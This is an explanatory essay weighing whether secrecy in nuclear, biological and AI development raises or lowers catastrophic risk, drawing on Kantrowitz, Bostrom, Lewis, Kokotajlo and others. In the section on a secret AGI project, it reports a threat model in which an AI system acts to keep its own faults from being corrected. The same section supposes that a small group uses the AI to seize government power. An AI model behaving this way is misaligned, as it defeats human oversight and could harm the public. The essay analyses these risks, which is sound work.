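# Does secrecy in dual-use technology development increase catastrophic risk?

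## What secrecy means in dual-use research and what is disputed

Dual-use technology is technology or knowledge that can be beneficial but can also cause serious military, criminal or accidental harm. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. Experiments that show which mutations help a virus spread can guide vaccine makers, but the altered virus may escape the laboratory, or someone may copy the work to make a weapon. An AI model that finds flaws in encryption helps engineers replace weak systems and helps intruders break into them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a model that has found such flaws.

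Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. Much dual-use technology does not pose a risk of that size. Righetti and Boulanin report in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) that Ukrainian manufacturers build attack drones around Betaflight, a free flight-control program. These drones are deadly, but none of them threatens a whole country. The dispute over secrecy matters most for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, more recently, advanced AI, where the potential harm is largest. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse AI risk, lists possible harms that include AI helping malicious people design biological or cyber weapons now beyond their reach, and autonomous systems acting outside human oversight.

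Definitions of dual-use vary in ways that matter for secrecy. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) compares several. The European Commission counts goods that have both civil and military uses. The US National Academy of Sciences, writing about biology in 2004, meant technologies that can be used for human betterment or misused for bioterrorism. A group at the University of Maryland also included well-meant research that causes harm by accident. If hostile users are the only danger, keeping the knowledge from them seems to address most of the problem. But if accidents count, people inside the project can also cause harm, and secrecy alone does not make them careful.

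### What a project hides, from whom and for how long

In *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, the historian of science Steven Shapin (2021) describes a secret as something that certain people know and mean certain others not to know. On this view, secrecy means deliberately keeping specific information from specific people for some period, so two projects that both count as "secret" may have very little in common.

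A project can hide its existence, its capabilities (what the technology can do), its methods, the evidence about its safety, or its accidents. It can also hide some of these and disclose others. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb was possible and that the United States had one, but much of the knowledge needed to make one stayed secret. With AI, the most sensitive part of the method is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, because whoever has them can run a copy. A developer could guard the weights closely and still publish a safety case (a written, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use), or it could release the weights and keep the safety case private.

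Whom a project keeps information from matters as much as what it keeps secret. It may want to keep information from rival states or companies, criminals, the public, legislators, other scientists or its own staff, and it may succeed with some and fail with others. According to Shapin, Stalin probably knew of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, through the spy Klaus Fuchs when only a handful of congressmen officially knew of it and perhaps one employee in a hundred knew its purpose. Other arrangements are deliberately narrower. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

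How long a secret can last depends on what kind of secret it is. Arvin Quist, who wrote a guide for people who classify documents at the US Department of Energy, distinguishes two kinds in *Subjective and Objective Secrets*. An invasion date is a subjective secret. Somebody chose it, so an enemy cannot work it out and has to steal it. The planners can change it at the last moment, and it stops being secret when the troops land. The amount of uranium-235 that a bomb needs is an objective secret, a fact of nature that any competent laboratory with the right materials can measure. The physicist L. N. Ridenour told a Senate committee in 1946 that his listeners had no way of finding out a number he had thought of and kept to himself, but that if he refused to tell them the critical mass, they could find it without his help.

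Three groups in three countries independently found the approximate number of neutrons that a splitting uranium nucleus releases, within a few weeks of each other in March and April 1939, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. Engineering methods are harder to reproduce than a single measurement because they involve hundreds of small problems, but another country can solve these, often in a different way. Secrecy therefore delays the spread of both facts and methods, and the dispute is over how long the delay lasts and what is sacrificed for it. In *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy* (1989), Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, supported government secrecy about precise technical details but proposed a limit on how long it should last.

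### The instruments of secrecy

The most formal instrument is state classification, in which officials give information a designation such as "Secret" and restrict access to it. In the United States the general rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Congressional Research Service (2025) still described in December 2025 as the guidance for federal agencies. An official with the authority to classify must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is Top Secret if the expected damage is "exceptionally grave", Secret if it is serious, and Confidential if it is less than serious. The official also sets a date for declassification. The default is ten years if the official cannot determine an earlier date, and the usual maximum is 25 years, with exceptions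 that include key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

The same order forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an organisation embarrassment. Officials therefore may not classify an accident merely because it looks bad. But an honest accident report may have to describe the design of the device that failed, which gives officials a lawful reason to withhold it.

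Information about nuclear weapons is subject to separate, stricter secrecy rules. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, no matter who produced the data or where. Lawyers and historians came to call such knowledge "born secret". Unlike the general rules, which cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, the nuclear rules cover even a private citizen's own calculations. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) dates the most recent use of that power to 2001.

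Under compartmentalisation, managers give each project member only the information they judge necessary for that person's task, so that a spy or a careless talker can reveal only a fragment. Quist notes that this rule can stop a scientist from fully discussing a problem with a colleague in another group of the same organisation, even when both hold the same security clearance. The rule therefore protects the secret but also reduces the number of people who could notice that two fragments do not fit together.

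Companies protect commercially valuable knowledge, such as manufacturing processes and recipes, as trade secrets. A court can forbid someone who steals a trade secret to use it, or order them to pay damages, but the law does not protect against a competitor who discovers the same thing independently. Quist points out that trade secrets closely resemble the technical information that governments classify. However, an official who classifies information has to describe a harm to the nation, while a company only needs to have something worth keeping from competitors. AI developers ordinarily keep details of unreleased models secret on this commercial basis.

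Scientists can also choose to withhold a paper. In early 1940 a few American physicists began to withhold their results on nuclear fission from journals because they feared helping Nazi Germany build a bomb, but they kept sharing them with American colleagues in the field. The group that discovered plutonium sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, and the details appeared only after the war, as Bernstein recounts in *Secrets*. Voluntary restraint of this sort takes little effort and needs no statute, but it works only if everyone who has the result withholds it.

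### Four routes to catastrophe

Secrecy can affect the chance of catastrophe in several ways, and most of the confusion in the debate comes from considering only one at a time. The people running a project may cause an accident, such as a pathogen leak, an unintended warhead detonation, or the loss of control of an AI system. Knowledge may also spread to someone who misuses it. This second risk is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

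Rivals may also race or go to war. In a technology race, competitors try to build something first, and each can move faster by putting less effort into safety. The cryptographer Martin Hellman argued in *Military Secrecy Threatens the Peace in This Nuclear Age* (1985), an opinion piece for Newsday, that secrecy helps to win a war but makes war harder to prevent. Finally, the people who hold a powerful technology may use it to dominate everyone else, which is easier if few others know they have it.

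A single act of secrecy can push these risks in opposite directions, as a case from December 2026 shows. Two AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were each testing unreleased models when their researchers independently found flaws in the mathematics behind part of the internet's encryption. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said that they had reported the flaws to the US government, restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not name any algorithm. This secrecy plainly helps against misuse, since a criminal who learns only that some flaw exists would still have to do a great deal of mathematics to exploit it. It also allows time for repair. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer encryption, built on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027.

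Withholding an attack has a drawback, because outside cryptographers cannot examine it. The companies themselves observed that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. In July Anthropic had been more open about its attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the finder of a full attack of that kind can send over the code, and anyone can check that it recovers keys.

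In December the public had only conflicting official warnings to go on. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but a notice it issued with two other agencies on the same day found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (2026), by Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets. Meanwhile, almost nobody except two companies and the officials they consult knows where some of the internet's encryption fails, which is a modest concentration of power.

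Whether keeping the flaws secret is worthwhile depends on how soon someone else will find them. They are objective secrets in Quist's sense, meaning others can discover them independently, and the companies conceded that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Secrecy improves safety a lot if rediscovery is years away, but if a hostile laboratory already has the same results, secrecy mainly keeps defenders from knowing which systems to replace first.

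The question is about secrecy's net effect, so people who accept the same list of dangers can still disagree about the answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, writes in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that he once opposed openness about the most advanced AI because he expected it to intensify the race. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, and he worries more about a tiny group deciding in private whether a system is safe and then holding the power it confers. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), in *The Weapon of Openness*, defined openness as public access to the information that public decisions require. He granted that it also strengthens adversaries, and asked what it contributes on balance to a society's survival. National survival is a different measure from catastrophic risk, since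 a policy could help one country outlast its enemies and still leave the world in more danger.

### Secrecy and scrutiny

Many arguments against secrecy are really arguments against work that gets no outside scrutiny. Outside scrutiny means examination by competent people who do not depend on the project for pay, promotion or permission to speak. They need not be members of the public, so a reviewer with a security clearance can qualify if they answer to a different agency. A famous professor would not qualify if the project could silence them.

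A US arrangement for AI comes close to allowing scrutiny while preserving secrecy. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued in June 2026, the president told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. He also told them to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The examiners would not work for the developer, and their findings need not be made public. But participation is voluntary, and the tests cover cyber capabilities, not safety as a whole.

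The general classification rules also let people with authorised access challenge a decision to classify, and an impartial official or panel can review that decision. The review considers whether the information should be secret, not whether the project is dangerous.

Even reviewers with access to secret work are limited in what they can do. Quist warns that a classified report may reach only a few readers, none of whom has the expertise for an exacting review. Reviewers also cannot examine a project they have never heard of, so hiding a project's existence is more serious than hiding its methods. The same problem arises with internal deployment, a developer's use of an AI model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that unannounced major deployments could account for a disproportionate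 share of a developer's risk.

Openness makes scrutiny possible but does not guarantee it. Anyone can inspect ROS, a widely used open software system for robots, but Righetti and Boulanin note that most of its users acknowledge investing too little in cybersecurity.

Opinion on secrecy's net effect falls into roughly three camps. The first holds that secrecy makes catastrophe more likely because it removes outside criticism, hides accidents and leaves rivals to guess what is being developed. The second holds that secrecy reduces the risk by keeping dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse or mishandle it. The third holds that the effect depends on what a project hides and from whom. This camp favours selective secrecy, which means hiding information that would help others do harm while disclosing what people need to judge safety.

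## The case that secrecy raises catastrophic risk

After the physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark to England in the autumn of 1943, the British government told him about the atomic bomb project, which was already well advanced. By July 1944 he had written President Roosevelt a memorandum warning that, without an agreement on control, the bomb might bring a temporary advantage and then "a perpetual menace to human security". Bohr made the memorandum public in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), after six years of private appeals had failed.

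Several countries had started to explore atomic weapons in secret because each was afraid of being left behind, and Bohr expected the same fear to drive a competition after the war. He also expected bomb material to become easier to make, until any large industrial nation could arm itself. Governments would not trust each other's promises without a way to check them, so he wanted universal access to scientific information and international control over every major technical enterprise, including military ones. He thought this was feasible because making the material takes an unusual industrial effort, which inspectors could supervise if they had the right to.

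Bohr wanted this openness to be mutual and to come with a guarantee of common security. *Bohr sees a second chance and ups* quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr thought people needed privacy to make and correct mistakes, but that anything that might threaten the world's security had to be open to the world. Oppenheimer also wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr knew openness would be out of character for the Soviet Union, and for that reason wanted to consult its government very early, while it was still an ally.

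Neither Roosevelt nor Churchill took up the idea, so nobody knows whether it would have worked in 1944. Soviet initiatives of 1986–89 did something similar by opening nuclear weapons programmes to foreign scrutiny. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel credits them with helping to end the arms race. But Mikhail Gorbachev's chief adviser on nuclear arms control started those initiatives, so they may have been as much a result of better relations as a cause.

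### How secret projects keep their mistakes

Kantrowitz took the title of *The Weapon of Openness* from a remark by Bohr, but he was mainly interested in what secrecy does inside a project. He had spent much of his career in defence technology. *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, T. A. Heppenheimer's profile of him in *Reason*, describes how his experiments helped stop missile warheads from burning up as they re-entered the atmosphere.

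Kantrowitz argues that secrecy changes what scientists are rewarded for. Academic scientists advance by publishing. Staff on a secret project cannot publish, so they advance by pleasing their superiors, and access to deeper secrets becomes a mark of rank. Secrecy hurts new ideas first, because someone with an unwelcome idea usually has to win support outside a hierarchy before the hierarchy will listen, and secrecy makes that much harder. Outside experts cannot point out a flaw in work they have never seen, and an insider who finds the flaw cannot ask them for help.

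Kantrowitz distinguished "ordinary" errors from "cherished" ones. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anybody powerful, but a cherished error has somebody's prestige, political position or money behind it, so removing it takes a fight. In open science, the two sides fight in meetings and journals. Kantrowitz thought that in a secret project the dispute almost inevitably becomes a political battle, which the stronger side wins, though both sides argue in scientific jargon.

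His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for defences against nuclear missiles. Its leaders constantly needed allies. A purely technical choice might decide whether money went to Ohio or Texas, and admitting a weakness might cost the project part of its budget. In an unclassified project, the leaders would at least have to answer critics from the wider scientific community. But officials had classified the work on countermeasures, such as decoys that a defence might mistake for warheads. Whether the whole system could work probably depended on those countermeasures, and the public debate about them consisted of rival authorities interpreting secret information.

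Finally, secrecy lets bad decisions go unpunished. Reagan's 1982 secrecy order, like Obama's later one, forbade officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency. Kantrowitz remarked that this amounts to ordering criminals not to conceal their crimes. Officials who use secrecy to escape blame find that it works and nobody stops them. Their colleagues then do the same, and the rule becomes harder to enforce as the practice spreads.

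Kantrowitz drew his best evidence from cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research in the field because a handful of mathematicians might reveal to other countries that those countries' codes were insecure. Kantrowitz inferred that the agency believed a small open group would find things that the best secret work in those countries would miss. If so, the NSA's own secret work might miss them too. Heppenheimer's profile adds that in both world wars the Germans kept using codes that the British had broken.

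Another case comes from *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter of Quist's guide for classifiers. In 1912 and 1913 the British navy chose a system for aiming its ships' guns, and kept the candidates and the selection process secret. Largely because of this secrecy, it picked an inferior system and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland.

These examples support the mechanism, but they are about losing battles and leaking messages. Kantrowitz was writing about military strength, and one of his main complaints was that secrecy slows progress, which someone who fears a new weapon might welcome. His argument bears on catastrophic risk mainly where a secret project succeeds in building something dangerous without having corrected its cherished errors. He expected secrecy to do the most damage when a project attempts a large advance, because planning then counts for less and the project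 has to learn from its mistakes. First attempts at a powerful technology are usually attempts at a large advance.

### Why secrecy might work briefly and then decay

The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample, since it was secret, compartmentalised and successful. Kantrowitz answered that corruption takes time to spread. A government facing an emergency sets up a new organisation and recruits people from open institutions. These recruits bring their habits with them and may not tolerate colleagues who use secrecy for personal advancement, so for a short time the organisation has the advantages of secrecy without most of the disadvantages. He was convinced that the war would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered it with a mature secrecy system.

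Quist's chapter attributes the same success to the project's staff. The project employed most of the leading nuclear physicists and chemists of the United States, Britain and Canada, along with refugees from continental Europe, so the people best able to find errors already worked on it. If Kantrowitz is right, a secret project should get worse as it ages, whereas on Quist's account it should get worse when it no longer employs most of the experts, which could happen in its first year or never.

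Gregory Lewis, who works on biosecurity, doubts that secret research organisations deteriorate over time. The NSA, the large defence contractors and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) have done secret technical work for decades, and from a quick look at their work in the 1950s and the 1980s, he sees no sign that they got dramatically worse. He admits that the comparison is murky, since bigger budgets could have hidden a decline, but he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who claim one. He also thinks the NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before anyone published it. More generally, he objects that listing ways secrecy can go wrong does not establish how much secrecy is best. Similarly, most people value personal freedom and can easily imagine psychiatric detention going badly wrong, but that does not settle when doctors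 should detain a patient.

Will Bradshaw, in a sympathetic commentary on Kantrowitz's essay, concedes that it gives few concrete examples and even fewer sources, and he does not think it should persuade anyone with a considered view in favour of secrecy. But he argues that the Manhattan Project fits Kantrowitz's theory, and that refuting the theory would take big successes from institutions with a long history of secret research. He also expects secret organisations to contain more waste than anyone can see, because the people inside have strong reasons to hide it.

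The NSA's discovery seems to be such a success, but one success is little evidence of how well the agency usually performs. Bradshaw himself raises another difficulty, which is that private companies routinely develop products in secret and do not seem to deteriorate. Kantrowitz had a partial answer. He treated the market as a check that secret government work lacks, since customers abandon products that do not work. But customers are a much weaker check on unreleased products, or on a fault that appears only once and does enormous damage.

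Bradshaw and Lewis agree that the main uncertainty is whether the drawbacks of secrecy keep growing or stay roughly constant. This matters a great deal for deciding how long an agency should stay secret, but less for catastrophic risk, since a project that has always been slightly worse at finding its own errors can cause a disaster even if it never gets any worse at this. Kantrowitz knew that his historical evidence was limited, and told Heppenheimer that he wanted to know the history of secrecy better so that he could make the case properly.

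### An official version

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, supported parts of the argument. Its members, who included Edward Teller, warned that classifying technical information "may easily do far more harm than good by stifling critical discussion and review". They agreed that known weaknesses in weapons should stay secret, particularly until someone fixed them, but worried that the same secrecy might keep people from recognising or repairing the problem.

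In 1997 the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress had set up under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reached similar conclusions in *Protecting Secrets and Reducing Secrecy*. It explained that secrecy can undermine judgement by limiting input, review and criticism, which lets officials avoid scrutiny that might challenge their long-held beliefs. It also found that officials mixed secrecy that protects the nation with secrecy that mainly protects their own power.

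In *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan described government as a market in which agencies hoard and trade secrets. In the 1940s, army codebreakers began to read Soviet messages about espionage in the United States. They shared the results with the FBI, which kept most of them in its director's vault. A cipher clerk told the Soviets about the project in 1948, but the CIA learned of it only in 1952, and historians have found no definitive evidence that anyone ever told President Truman.

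Moynihan's closest approach to a global catastrophe is the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in April 1961. Officials planned it in secret and expected a popular rising against Fidel Castro, which did not happen. Moynihan thought that the failure arguably led to the Cuban Missile Crisis the following year. Yet a researcher at Princeton had surveyed a thousand Cubans in 1960 and found overwhelming support for Castro. The survey was public and government agencies had copies, so secrecy had not kept the facts from them. Moynihan suspected that officials would have paid more attention if the survey had been classified. That fits a culture that undervalues open information, but it also means that publishing the facts was not enough. (He mentions Chernobyl too, as a disaster that Soviet leaders thought they could hide.)

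The commission accepted that officials sometimes need privacy to try out tentative ideas and abandon bad ones. This runs against Kantrowitz, because here secrecy helps people disagree. The commission studied rules and procedures, not particular secret operations, so its findings on judgement are informed opinion rather than measurements. Its main proposal was a law to govern classification. Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious*, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out.

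### A few dozen people and a powerful AI

In his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo applies the same worry to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would wait longer because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown. He expects them to use the system to build more powerful ones in the meantime.

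Under those conditions, only a few dozen people would be responsible for making the system trustworthy and for finding out whether it was. Only a similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would read their reports. That group would decide which concerns to dismiss as implausible and which remedies cost too much. Kokotajlo expects the White House to bring in few outside experts because each one might leak.

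He thinks the most likely result is that this group wrongly concludes that its AI is safe. Some faults lead an AI system to prevent people from finding and repairing them, and he expects at least a few of these when development is hurried and largely automated. Even one could be catastrophic once people have given a very capable system wide access and authority. In Kantrowitz's account, cherished errors survive because powerful people defend them, but an AI system could also act to keep its own faults from being corrected.

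The danger remains even if the AI is safe. The same few people would then have unprecedented power, and could instruct their AI to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also suggests that they might ask the AI how to avoid prosecution for reckless decisions they had made along the way.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness, and he feared that the winner of a fiercer race might be whoever cut the most corners on safety or used the AI most aggressively to seize power. He now expects rivals to race hard anyway, and he believes the Chinese government will find out about an American project whether or not the American public does.

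Kokotajlo also changed his mind about two things that have less to do with rivals. He used to treat openness as a single scale from total secrecy to published weights, but he now favours showing outsiders the safety evidence while keeping the weights from terrorists. He had also assumed that the way to stop bad people seizing power was for good people to build AGI first, but he has come to think that good people would be tempted to seize power too. He says he is not confident in any of this. His argument is a forecast about a kind of project that did not exist when he wrote, and it depends heavily on his claim that secrecy would not slow rivals much.

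### How much extra reviewers help

One benefit of openness that Kokotajlo lists is 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower for studying the models and the safety case. A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why that could matter. Suppose a system has one dangerous flaw, and each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of spotting it. The chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 12 reviewers, 84% for 36 (about the few dozen in Kokotajlo's scenario), and more than 99.9% for 200.

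A few dozen reviewers usually find a single flaw. But if the system has three, 36 reviewers find all of them only 60% of the time, while 200 still almost always do.

All of this assumes that reviewers find flaws independently. Suppose instead that half of all dangerous flaws lie in a blind spot common to the whole field, and that each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding any of the others. The average reviewer still has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw, but no number of reviewers can raise the overall chance above 50%. If everyone reasons identically, 200 reviewers are no more likely to find a flaw than one. Reviewers also need access. If the developer withholds the test data, an outsider's chance might fall from 5% to 0.1%.

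| Assumption | 12 reviewers | 36 reviewers | 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5% chance each | 46% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Half of flaws in a shared blind spot | 36% | 49% | 50% |
| Everyone reasons identically | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Independent but without the data, 0.1% each | 1% | 4% | 18% |

Twelve insiders with the data therefore do better than 200 outsiders without it, 46% to 18%. Showing the full evidence for a safety case to a dozen strangers who were trained in different places and disagree with each other may achieve more than publishing a summary to thousands of readers.

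Extra reviewers also raise false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, 200 reviewers will produce about ten mistaken warnings about a sound system, and someone has to work out which warnings are real. Kokotajlo concedes that the same tiny group of biased people would still make the decisions, but he hopes they would hear a wider range of voices first.

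## The case that secrecy lowers catastrophic risk

Publishing the details of a dangerous technology makes them available to people who want to misuse it as well as to helpful reviewers. The case for secrecy rests on the fact that publication can't be reversed. Scientists who wrongly withhold a result can still publish it next year, forgoing whatever good it would have done in the meantime, but they can't take back published instructions for killing millions of people. Someone can accept everything Kantrowitz wrote about cherished errors and still want those instructions kept out of journals.

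In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued ways in which true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as making a bomb by splitting atoms, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared laboratory needs to work out the details itself. Sometimes demonstrating that something is possible is enough to create a hazard, because others then know that copying it is worth the effort.

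An attention hazard can come from facts that are already public. There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for the effective ones. Experts who publicly rank a country's worst vulnerabilities do part of that search.

Secrecy works differently on each of these. A project can keep a data file secret and still discuss most of its work. To hide the fact that something is possible, it usually has to hide its results or its existence, which shuts out reviewers altogether. Secrecy can also create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices an attempt to suppress an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

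Bostrom listed the hazards without trying to measure how common or serious they are, and he did not conclude that scientists should keep more secrets. He thought that in many cases the best response was to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, and he quoted Kantrowitz on how insiders use secrets to get ahead.

### One optimist is enough

Several groups can reach the same result at about the same time, as physicists counting fission neutrons did in 1939, and any one of them can make it public. Suppose ten well-meaning groups hold a result that is too dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%.

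Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If each of *n* groups independently has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the probability that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 10%, this probability is 41% for five groups and 88% for twenty. To keep the overall risk for ten groups at 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 1%.

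As with extra reviewers, the result depends on how independently the groups reason. If all ten reason identically, the risk stays at 10%. Otherwise, each new person with access makes it more likely both that information leaks and that someone catches a mistake.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person acts about 16% of the time, and at least one of four acts about half the time. At three standard deviations below zero, the chance that any of five people acts is under 1%. So the unilateralist's curse is worst for results whose danger is debatable, and much weaker for those that nearly every expert would recognise as catastrophic.

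If the ten groups agreed to obey a majority vote, six of them would have to make the mistake at once, which would happen about once in 7,000 cases. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines. But laboratories that hide their work from one another may not know that anyone else faces the same choice, and then they cannot vote together, so this kind of secrecy makes the curse harder to overcome.

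The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse. When any one of several parties can block an action, the group will act too rarely. If papers need approval from five agencies, too many will stay secret, because each added agency raises the chance that at least one will wrongly object.

One of the paper's real cases concerns the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy let a small elite make policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake.

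They also concede that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with clearance to read them would presumably have voted against it. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that such unilateral acts are mostly beneficial. History is a poor guide, partly because people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. Even if unilateral acts do good on average, the average matters less when a single failure could kill millions.

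### Dangerous knowledge in biology

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) makes the biosecurity version of the argument. It argues that the main security concern in biology is shifting from physical materials, such as virus samples, to information. (This is the same Gregory Lewis who doubts that secret organisations decay.)

On their account, the danger of a fact depends on who might misuse it. If the likely misusers are a few sophisticated states, researchers can share facts that are easy to discover, since those states probably know them already. If the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, even an easily discovered fact can be risky to publish, because many of them would never have discovered it themselves. When a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to share.

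In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that someone could use the same method to defeat the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government favoured publication largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar virus without foreseeing the danger. Some experts added that the paper helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone was not enough and prompting work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues are more wary because the worst case is a vaccine-resistant smallpox that threatens civilisation. They think that publishing to raise the alarm may need a stronger justification when the stakes are that high.

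In 2013, by contrast, the discoverers of an apparently new botulinum toxin reported that existing antitoxins did not work against it, and withheld its genetic sequence because there was no treatment. This also severely limited the number of groups that could develop one. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria and tested the toxin, they contradicted the original findings about both its novelty and the antitoxins. Secrecy had slowed the correction of an ordinary error, much as Kantrowitz would have expected. The toxin was also less frightening than smallpox, since even states had struggled to kill large numbers of people with such poisons. Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure would probably have been better.

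Work on H5N1 bird flu posed a harder choice. In 2011 a Dutch virologist described at a conference how his laboratory had made the virus contagious between mammals, and an American advisory board later recommended against publishing his paper and a similar one. Publishing the papers could help someone build such a virus, but withholding them could hinder the people who monitor wild flu strains and need to know which mutations to look for.

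Openness can also increase risk without revealing any technique. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan inferred that the weapons must be useful and developed its own. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. A public argument over whether to suppress a paper can similarly draw attention to it.

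For this reason Lewis and colleagues want scientists to consider the hazard before they do the experiment. *Open sharing of biotechnology research* (2022), a summary of work by James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink, adds that many biologists now post papers online before journal review, so a check at journal publication comes too late.

It is hard to know how much misuse a single paper makes possible. After a team published its synthesis of horsepox, another relative of smallpox, Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was an example of the unilateralist's curse, with one scientist in a hundred pursuing what the others would have left alone. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that making such viruses would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some groups. Both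 could be right, since a paper may be useless to an amateur and still save a skilled team months of work.

### Who gains more from publication

The toxin case shows that hiding a weakness also hides it from people who could fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

Publishing research helps an attacker only if they are skilled enough to use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. The attackers who gain most are therefore those of middling skill, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", because a world-class laboratory would have found the result anyway and an incompetent group could not use it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new insight mainly helps strong teams that could not quite have reached it themselves,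 while code helps weaker ones, and model weights help anyone who cannot afford to train the model.

Disclosing a problem helps defenders if they didn't already know about it, a remedy exists, and they can get that remedy to everyone who is exposed. This is often easy with ordinary software flaws, because programmers can write a patch within weeks and distribute it through automatic updates. Attackers also have a good chance of finding such flaws by themselves, so secrecy achieves little. Disclosure therefore often improves security, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

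Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Disclosure favors attackers even more in nuclear engineering, since a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a bomb but does not help anyone design a better bunker. The encryption flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026 fall between software bugs and locks, because a remedy exists but takes months to install.

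Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned that AI misuse often exploits human habits. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people cannot stop trusting familiar voices as easily as they can install an update. Tools that detect AI-generated material help less than they seem to, because an attacker can use the same tools to find fakes that pass.

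Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing, since every group can say this. They want researchers to ask themselves what decision they would like the whole field to make, which is also a way to resist the unilateralist's curse.

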